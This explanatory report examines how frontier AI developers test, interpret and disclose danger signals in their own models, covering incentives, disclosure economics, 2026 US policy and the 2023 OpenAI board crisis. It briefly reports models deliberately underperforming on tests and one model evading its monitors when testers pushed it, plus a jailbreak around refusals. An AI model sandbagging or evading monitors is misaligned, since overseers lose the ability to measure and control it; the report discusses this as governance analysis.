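# AI developers as finders and judges of danger in their own models

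## What does it mean for a developer to judge its own danger signals?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build such models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The frontier moves whenever a better model appears, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what models can do and sets no minimum for size or computing power.

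AI developers test their models for danger, usually before release. Some tests check for misuse, such as whether a model would help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. Others look for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, for instance by deceiving them or going beyond the task they set. A danger signal is a test result, incident or staff report suggesting that a model could cause serious harm. The developer then has to work out what the signal means and what to do about a product it paid to build and hopes to sell.

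### One signal, five steps

In this invented example, a company is three weeks away from releasing a new model. Its staff want to know whether the model would help an amateur plan a biological weapon. They recruit forty people with no laboratory training, give twenty the model and the other twenty only a search engine, and ask specialists to grade the plan each person writes. The specialists think nine of the plans from the model group could work, compared with four from the search engine group.

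Before a test begins, someone chooses its subject, the version of the model and the number of volunteers. A company that would rather find nothing can use each choice to make danger less likely to show up. It can test for chemical weapons, where its last model was weak, and leave biology for the next quarter. It can test a version from before the final round of training, or recruit forty people when two hundred would have given a clearer answer. All of these choices have innocent explanations, mostly time and money, so an outsider who learns of them still can't tell much about the motive.

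Gallagher describes one such dispute in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, Google promises to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional ones.

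Next, someone runs the test, and they largely decide how hard to try. The volunteers might have two hours with the model or five days, and they might or might not get a lesson in how to question it. The model might have web access and software tools, or it might have to work from memory. Most important, it might refuse to discuss weapons at all. If staff score each refusal as a failure to help, they learn little about what the model knows, and a determined user may find a way around the refusals. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* mentions that AI companies give government testers versions with reduced guardrails, presumably for this reason.

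A model can also underperform on purpose, which makes its danger signals harder to judge whatever the company's motives. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model could evade its monitors when testers pushed it to. So the company also has to decide how much effort to put into ruling out deliberate underperformance.

Developers then have to interpret the result, usually by comparing it with a capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability, set in the developer's safety framework, that triggers stronger protections or a pause. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found this arrangement in most of them. If the threshold in the example is "meaningful help to a novice", the developer has to decide whether nine successes against four cross it.

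The success rate more than doubled, from 20% to 45%, but the groups are small. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would still occur by chance about 18 times in 100. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5 in 100, so the company can truthfully write that it found no statistically significant effect. With a hundred people in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand trials, and that statement would be false. The decision to recruit only forty people therefore largely determined what the company could say about the result. A company due to launch in three weeks might not run the bigger test that a worried reader of the same data would order.

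The wording of thresholds also leaves room for interpretation. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, find that thresholds differ so much between companies that third parties have difficulty verifying whether a model has crossed one. Developers also have trouble applying their own thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. Gallagher describes a dispute over wording. In February 2026 OpenAI classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which on one reading of its framework called for safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and read it as requiring those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously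 for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, saw no ambiguity in the same text. No independent body existed to settle the dispute before OpenAI released the model.

Someone with authority, such as the chief executive, a committee or the board, then has to decide whether to release the model on schedule, add safeguards or shelve it. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as refusals, access limits, monitoring and security. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the company's term for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it in September 2026 with stronger protections, and the company itself judged whether they were strong enough.

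In the example, the biased company adds a filter against questions about weapons, tests it on the same questions its engineers had in mind when they built it, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. Or it postpones the public release, which looks responsible, but lets its own engineers keep using the model. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. Delaying the release keeps the model away from outside amateurs, but someone could still steal it, and a misaligned model could still do damage from within. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, so at least one developer treats internal deployment as a separate decision.

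Finally, outsiders may or may not learn the result. They learn it mainly from the system card, a document the developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Developers can revise the card after release. OpenAI (2026), for example, keeps a dated log of changes in the card for GPT-6 Astra, including a note added nineteen days after release about updated alignment evaluations. Some developers also publish a risk report, a periodic argument about how much catastrophic risk their models pose. Some also bring in an external evaluator, an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its risk claims.

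In its system card, the biased company says only that testing found no statistically significant effect on novices. It leaves out the numbers nine, four and forty. The company did hire an external evaluator, but only for hacking. Such omissions are a common enough worry that researchers have drawn up STREAM, a reporting framework for chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three of the more detailed reports of spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to see which parts of the method each developer had included.

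Nobody at the invented company has told a lie at any point.

### Not looking, misreading, not acting, not telling

It matters where the company went wrong, because that determines what the people inside it knew. If it never tested the model for biological risks, or tested too weakly to find any, it failed to look. No one there knows about the danger, and the chief executive can say under oath that the company has no evidence of it. If the staff saw the nine and the four and concluded that the model was harmless, they misread the signal, perhaps sincerely. If the executives accepted that the model was dangerous and released it anyway, or released it with protections they knew were weak, they failed to act.

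Not telling others about a danger is a separate matter, because a company can do everything else right and still keep quiet. Suppose it reads the result correctly, delays the model, fixes the problem and tells no one. Its own customers are safer, but a rival may be about to release a model with the same ability, and neither the rival nor any official has been warned.

A company that didn't look for danger, one that misread the signs and one that saw them but didn't act can look the same to an outsider, because each has a model on sale and a system card with nothing alarming in it. Telling them apart takes evidence that companies rarely publish, namely the test plan, the raw results and some record of who decided what. Many safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated protective step if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. An auditor who checks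 only whether the company kept such a promise can catch a failure to act, but not a failure to look or a misreading, because a company that never found that its model had reached the threshold has still kept its promise.

### Why developers hold both roles

Developers judge their own danger signals partly for practical reasons. A developer has the model months before anyone else, and it has the training data, the versions without safeguards and the staff who know how to get the most out of the model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, states that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Gallagher thinks self-judgement is failing but grants that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace.

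The other part is legal, and it became more complicated during 2026. As of early December, no federal statute requires an American developer to get official approval before releasing a model. State laws impose duties to publish and report, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the more demanding bills failed and the ones that passed mirror what industry already did. The industry's position has also shifted. *A live look at the Senate AI hearing* recounts how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate during the Biden presidency, then in Trump's second term called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous".

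On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the likely gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

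Ten days later, the government restricted access to AI models without a licensing law. On 12 June the Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), Anthropic disabled both models because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose it. The later explanation was that someone had found a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's refusals. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

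The Center for American Progress regards all this as licensing in everything but name. A White House official denied as much to CNBC, whose report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), has the official saying that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. In mid-October the framework for the voluntary reviews was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

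So American officials still don't have to make a decision before a release, but some now will. A developer whose model is very good at hacking can't count on making the final decision itself. The invented company probably can, because the executive order defines the models it covers by their cyber capabilities, and a model that helps with biological weapons but is mediocre at hacking could fall outside it. The government's testing centre does evaluate biological and chemical risks, but through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. When three more developers signed up in May, The Next Web noted that a company that found a dangerous capability could legally decline to submit the model. Even when officials do step in, they often start from tests that the developer chose and ran.

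Some people think it is roughly right for a developer to judge its own danger signals, because it is the best judge available. It sees the danger first and can repeat a doubtful test within days, while an official with a fixed rulebook would be applying rules written for older technology. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration whom Gallagher cites, similarly argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead.

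Others hold that no firm should have this power over its own product, even if it uses the power well. Jackson (2026) took that position in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the day after news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over poor results in alignment tests. Jackson thought the decision was right but that it was foolish to rely on OpenAI, or on competitors that were further behind, to keep deciding that way.

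## How could revenue and competition distort the judgement?

An honest, careful company can interpret its own tests correctly and still release a model that most people would want it to hold back. It keeps much of the profit from a release but would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so a risk that seems sensible for the company can be greater than the people around it would accept.

### The release decision as arithmetic

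A firm that releases a model now gains B, but the release has a probability p of causing a disaster with total harm H. The firm itself would bear a fraction s of that harm, through damages, lost customers and a collapsed share price, so its expected loss is p × s × H. It expects a net gain whenever p is below B/(sH). For everyone affected, including the firm, the limit is B/H, leaving aside the model's value to its users.

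Suppose releasing a model would bring $2 billion in benefits, all to the firm, and a disaster would cause $1 trillion in losses, 20% of them to the firm. The firm would lose $200 billion in a disaster, so it releases the model at any risk below 1%. When everyone's losses are counted, the release is worthwhile only if the risk is below 0.2%.

Suppose one model in a thousand of this kind would cause the disaster if released, and a danger test sounds an alarm for 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 such models, 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 safe ones would set off the alarm. A model that sets it off therefore has an 80 in 10,070 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.8%. That is roughly four times the risk the public would accept but still under the firm's limit, so an honest firm deciding on this alarm alone would release the model.

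A second, independent alarm would raise the probability to about 6%, and both the firm and the public would then want to stop. A clean second result would lower it to just under 0.2%, and both would want to release. Either result would settle the disagreement, and the firm has a selfish reason to run the test. There is about a one in ten chance of a second alarm, and releasing at 6% would mean an expected loss of $12 billion for a gain of $2 billion. On these numbers, the firm should be willing to give up roughly $1 billion to find out, and would skip the test only if waiting cost more than that.

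The public's limit of 0.2% can be disputed, because it assumes that users gain nothing from the model. If they gained $8 billion on top of the firm's $2 billion, the public's limit would also be 1% and the conflict would disappear. If they gained more, the firm would be the more cautious party. Someone enthusiastic about AI could well think the benefits are that large. But the choice is often between releasing now and releasing in a few months with better safeguards, in which case waiting would lose only a few months of those benefits.

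Nobody knows the true value of s, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion when it listed on the stock market. Either could in principle pay for a $1 trillion disaster, but neither could pay more than about a seventh of the cost of a $10 trillion one, even if it lost everything. Insurance might not cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

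### When a rival would release anyway

The calculation changes if a competitor has a similar model with a similar flaw. Suppose that whenever the firm's model would cause a disaster, there is a 90% chance that the rival's model would cause it anyway, and that the firm would lose its $200 billion whoever was to blame, because the disaster would wreck the whole industry. Holding back then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. The firm's limit rises from 1% to 10%, so it releases the model even after two alarms, when the chance of disaster is 6%. The limit for everyone affected also rises, but only to 2%.

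The rival can reason in the same way. If both release, each expects to lose more than $12 billion for the sake of $2 billion. Each would hold back if it were confident that the other would, because its limit returns to 1% when no rival model is on the market. Each company's decision therefore depends largely on what it believes the other will do, and a company that wants to release has a motive to believe that its rival will release too.

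*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a rule for cases where Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its models add little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The company's board and the trust that can elect most of the board must both approve the risk report.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this amounts to assuming a disaster hits all teams equally.

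Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each team regards the other's victory as worthless. A safety level of 0.3 means a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing anything below 0.3. It would do so, because it values a nearly 30% chance of winning without disaster more than losing. The follower gives up only once the leader has cut its own safety to 0.2, and the leader then wins with an 80% chance of disaster. If the teams were less hostile, and each valued the other's success at 60% of its own, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.5 and still win.

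The model assumes a single race with no second chances, while real developers release new models all the time and can often repair the last one, so the 80% shouldn't be taken literally. The direction of the effects is more useful. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other. This complicates the case for openness about safety tests, because a system card that reports how well a model can hack also lets rivals work out how far behind they are.

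*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that fear of coming second can make rivals deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The release arithmetic gives the same result when the rival is certain to cause the disaster anyway, because holding back then prevents nothing and the size of H no longer affects the decision.

Some people describe the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. It argues that racing isn't in the racer's own interest, partly because the rewards may be smaller than people assume and partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second point applies directly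 to the two firms above, because each firm's guess about the other led it to release after two alarms.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as a statement that it won't slow down frontier AI development on its own. On this reading, the company also expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI.

### Testing less and telling less

Economists have long studied a narrower question, which is when a seller will reveal bad news about its own product. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a hopeful answer. Under certain conditions, sellers will reveal it even if no law requires them to. Suppose buyers know that every developer has tested its model, and that a developer can stay silent but can't fake a result. The developer with the safest model publishes its result to get a better price. Buyers then think less of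 the silent developers, which gives the one with the next safest model a reason to publish. This repeats until only the developer with the least safe model is silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its model is the worst.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how this breaks down when buyers aren't sure that the seller has any results to hide. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay in proportion to the score they expect, and half of all developers have run the test. A developer with a bad score can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested. Under these assumptions, buyers would pay for a silent developer's model as if it scored about 41, so every tested developer with a lower score keeps quiet. Even if nine in ten have tested, those with scores below about 24 publish nothing. Frontier AI looks more like this than like the hopeful case, because outsiders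 seldom have a full list of the tests a developer ran.

The obvious remedy, a law that makes developers publish whatever they find, could discourage them from looking. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a seller who would have tested its product and revealed the result may choose not to test once disclosure is compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a similar trade-off. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms already have, but firms gather more when they can keep quiet about bad news, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

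If the firm with the $2 billion launch had time for only one test, it would prefer to skip it. Untested, its model carries a 0.1% risk, which is within everyone's limit. If the firm runs the test and has to publish an alarm, officials block the release. The firm then loses a launch that was still worth about $400 million to it, after allowing for its share of the losses from a possible disaster. Alarms come up about one time in ten, so the test costs the firm about $40 million on average, not counting the expense of running it. The same test is worth about $600 million to everyone affected.

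Legislators could require the test as well as the result, but someone would then have to specify how thorough the test must be, because a test on forty volunteers would satisfy a loosely written law.

### Believing the convenient answer

The examples so far have generously assumed that the firm reads its results without bias. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. If they are right, a safety team can make sincere errors that suit its employer.

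There is experimental evidence for this, though none of it comes from AI companies. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases in which accounting rules offered no clear answer. They told half of the auditors that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

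The gap is modest, but the auditors had good reason to be on guard against bias. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The client was also imaginary, so nobody stood to lose any business.

The second experiment put 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each side. After advising their own side, the agents wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million, so they had a reason to be accurate and no reason to favour their client. The sellers' agents nevertheless valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents realised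 that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $130,000, when they were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Moore and colleagues also gave some agents a flat fee, some a cut of the result and some a chance of future business, but this made no significant difference to their private valuations. With only 56 agents and a few dollars at stake, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of money, and it can't show what a fortune in shares would do. But even the agents on a flat fee favoured their clients. So taking away a safety team's shares probably wouldn't make it neutral, because its members would still work for the company whose model they were judging.

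A bias of this kind needn't be large to change a decision. In the example, two alarms raised the estimated risk to 6%. If the staff persuade themselves that the test gives a false alarm for 30% of safe models rather than 10%, the same two alarms imply a risk of about 0.7%, and the firm releases the model. A new danger test has little track record, so it would be hard to prove the staff wrong.

Judgement can also drift over years. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers studied it and found reasons to think it tolerable, and the shuttle kept coming back safely. In time they came to expect the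 damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved weren't knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. When some engineers objected to launching in unusually cold weather, they were arguing against a view everyone had accepted for years, that damage to the seals was tolerable.

An AI developer could drift in the same way, because a release after an alarm will usually go well. A firm that released ten models, each with an independent 0.8% risk of disaster, would have a 92% chance of seeing none. After ten releases without a disaster, its staff might reasonably feel that the alarm was oversensitive.

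### The money at stake in late 2026

A gain of $2 billion from releasing on time is a reasonable assumption. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If a delay lost the company an eighth of one quarter's sales, it would cost about $2 billion.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The payments are spread over years and the company expects to grow, but it has to grow to meet them. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. Customers, meanwhile,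 can cut their usage fairly quickly.

Anthropic could still afford to wait. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover its operating expenses for more than two years with no revenue. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. A three-month safety delay wouldn't threaten its survival. Sharma suggests that before every launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay and show which bills continue and what happens to cash and pay.

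Anthropic's place in the race is harder to protect with cash. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to those of its rivals. Over the same three months, OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion, which The Straits Times attributes to demand for its new AI software, while the company was also cutting prices aggressively. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's adjusted losses also grew, so it is under pressure too. If a few months with a weaker model can slow sales growth this quickly, the effect on near-term sales is enough to make an executive fear a delay, even without a distant race to AGI in mind.

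Mills reports that in the filing, Anthropic ties its success to having the best frontier models and concedes that their capabilities may then outpace its ability to develop and implement safety measures.

### What pulls towards caution

The same self-interest can make a company careful. If a model deletes a customer's files or leaks its data, the customer complains, leaves or sues, and the developer bears most of the cost. For faults like these, s is close to 1 and the firm's limit is close to everyone else's. The incentive to be careful is weakest for rare disasters that mostly hurt people who aren't its customers.

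Liability law can raise s. It also weakens the excuse that a rival would release anyway, which worked because the firm would lose its $200 billion whoever caused the disaster. If the firm lost money only when its own model was to blame, holding back would protect it whatever the rival did, so it would hold back at 6%.

Liability may help with testing too. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful. Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, because firms no longer care whether they reveal a risk. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, the trade-off remains. But strict liability works less well when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, or when the victims can't show which model was responsible.

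Reputation is a less dependable force, because a developer can lose business by showing restraint as well as by selling something dangerous. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic now warns investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

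Company law gives Anthropic's directors some freedom to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can cite that duty to justify delaying a profitable model, but it doesn't specify how much profit they should give up. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

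Staff are often the first to see a danger signal, and a developer would struggle to replace them. They can refuse to sign off on a test, resign or go public. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that people inside the company also worry about catastrophic risk. But its employees are also shareholders. According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so the value of most of their holdings still depended on what investors thought of the next launch.

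## What did the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 show?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, which the founders had designed to put the public's interests ahead of investors', dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The evidence that has come out since, much of it under oath, indicates that the directors acted because they didn't trust what Altman told them, and that they couldn't make his dismissal last. This is a narrower conclusion than the one many people drew from the board's defeat, which was that money beats safety. Nobody has shown that the directors were responding to a dangerous test result.

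### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit because its founders didn't want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis. In 2019 they needed more money than donors would give, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary to take investment. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and its operating agreement advised them to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Microsoft committed about $13 billion and got no seat on the board.

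The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. They owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and investors could not vote them out. If a launch carried a risk worth taking for the company but not for the public, their job was to put the public's interests first.

By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Several other directors had left that year. Sutskever testified in October 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most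 of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is a partial record of that testimony.

### The five days

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. Their public statement said that he had been "not consistently candid" with the board and that this had made the directors' job harder, but it gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did.

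Sutskever testified that over the weekend Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic, a rival, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found the company. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever opposed the merger, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

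OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but not in these. Her reply makes sense in principle, since a board that will never risk the company's survival can't credibly threaten to stop it. But employees who had just lost a popular chief executive, with no explanation, had little reason to agree.

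On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research division there. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated both men, Platformer reported. OpenAI had about 770 employees, and *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts the eventual number of signatories above 750. The signatories also called on the directors to resign and said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who left. Sutskever himself signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

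The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. It is impossible to tell how many people signed for this reason, because many also admired Altman or thought the board incompetent, and by Monday refusing to sign would have taken some courage. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about losing his own equity, and his lawyer instructed him not to reveal its value.

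Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, and by Wednesday 22 November the crisis was over. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chaired the new board, and the other members were former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman didn't regain his board seat at first, and he agreed to an investigation into what had happened. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

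### What the directors say they were told

The directors' complaints were mostly about the information they were given, and several concerned the safety checks on OpenAI's models. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, Lopatto reported in The Verge's live coverage of the trial, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board oversee him.

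Taylor and Summers defended Altman on this point in The Economist in 2024, describing ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to the question of whether OpenAI had released a dangerous new capability without the board's knowledge. But ChatGPT made OpenAI a commercial giant, and a board that learns of such a release from Twitter is poorly placed to weigh commercial interests against other concerns.

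The complaints about GPT-4 were more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that was supposed to review models before release. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told the directors in late 2022 that the committee had approved three contested features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested a version of GPT-4 in India before the committee had reviewed it, and a director learned of this from an employee, not from Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

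In both cases the directors wanted to know whether someone qualified had checked GPT-4 for danger, which didn't require them to know whether it was dangerous. On Hagey's account, they got a wrong answer. An outside director can't easily catch a false "yes" to that question. Toner caught this one because she asked to see the documents.

McCauley's complaint was about the board itself. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman then lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed. The paper also annoyed Sutskever, who thought it close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish it and at one point supported removing Toner.

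### Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony

Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever sent a 52-page memo about him to the three outside directors, who had asked for supporting screenshots. The memo opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever believed dismissal was the right response. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

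Sutskever's answers to a lawyer's questions made the memo look much weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had repeated her stories about Altman's exit from Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, and about a dispute over safety review, without speaking to the other people involved. When the lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The memo listed people the directors might want to talk to, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

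The dispute over safety review concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Murati had told Sutskever that Altman misrepresented the opinion of Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, on whether the model needed review by the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. In 2025 he admitted that he didn't know whether the committee had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he hadn't changed his mind about what happened, but had learned how much firsthand knowledge matters.

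Murati later testified that Altman had told her the legal department considered a review of the model unnecessary, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Kwon, whose account didn't match Altman's. Her testimony supports the memo on the point where it most needed support, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI released a model without review or that the model was unsafe.

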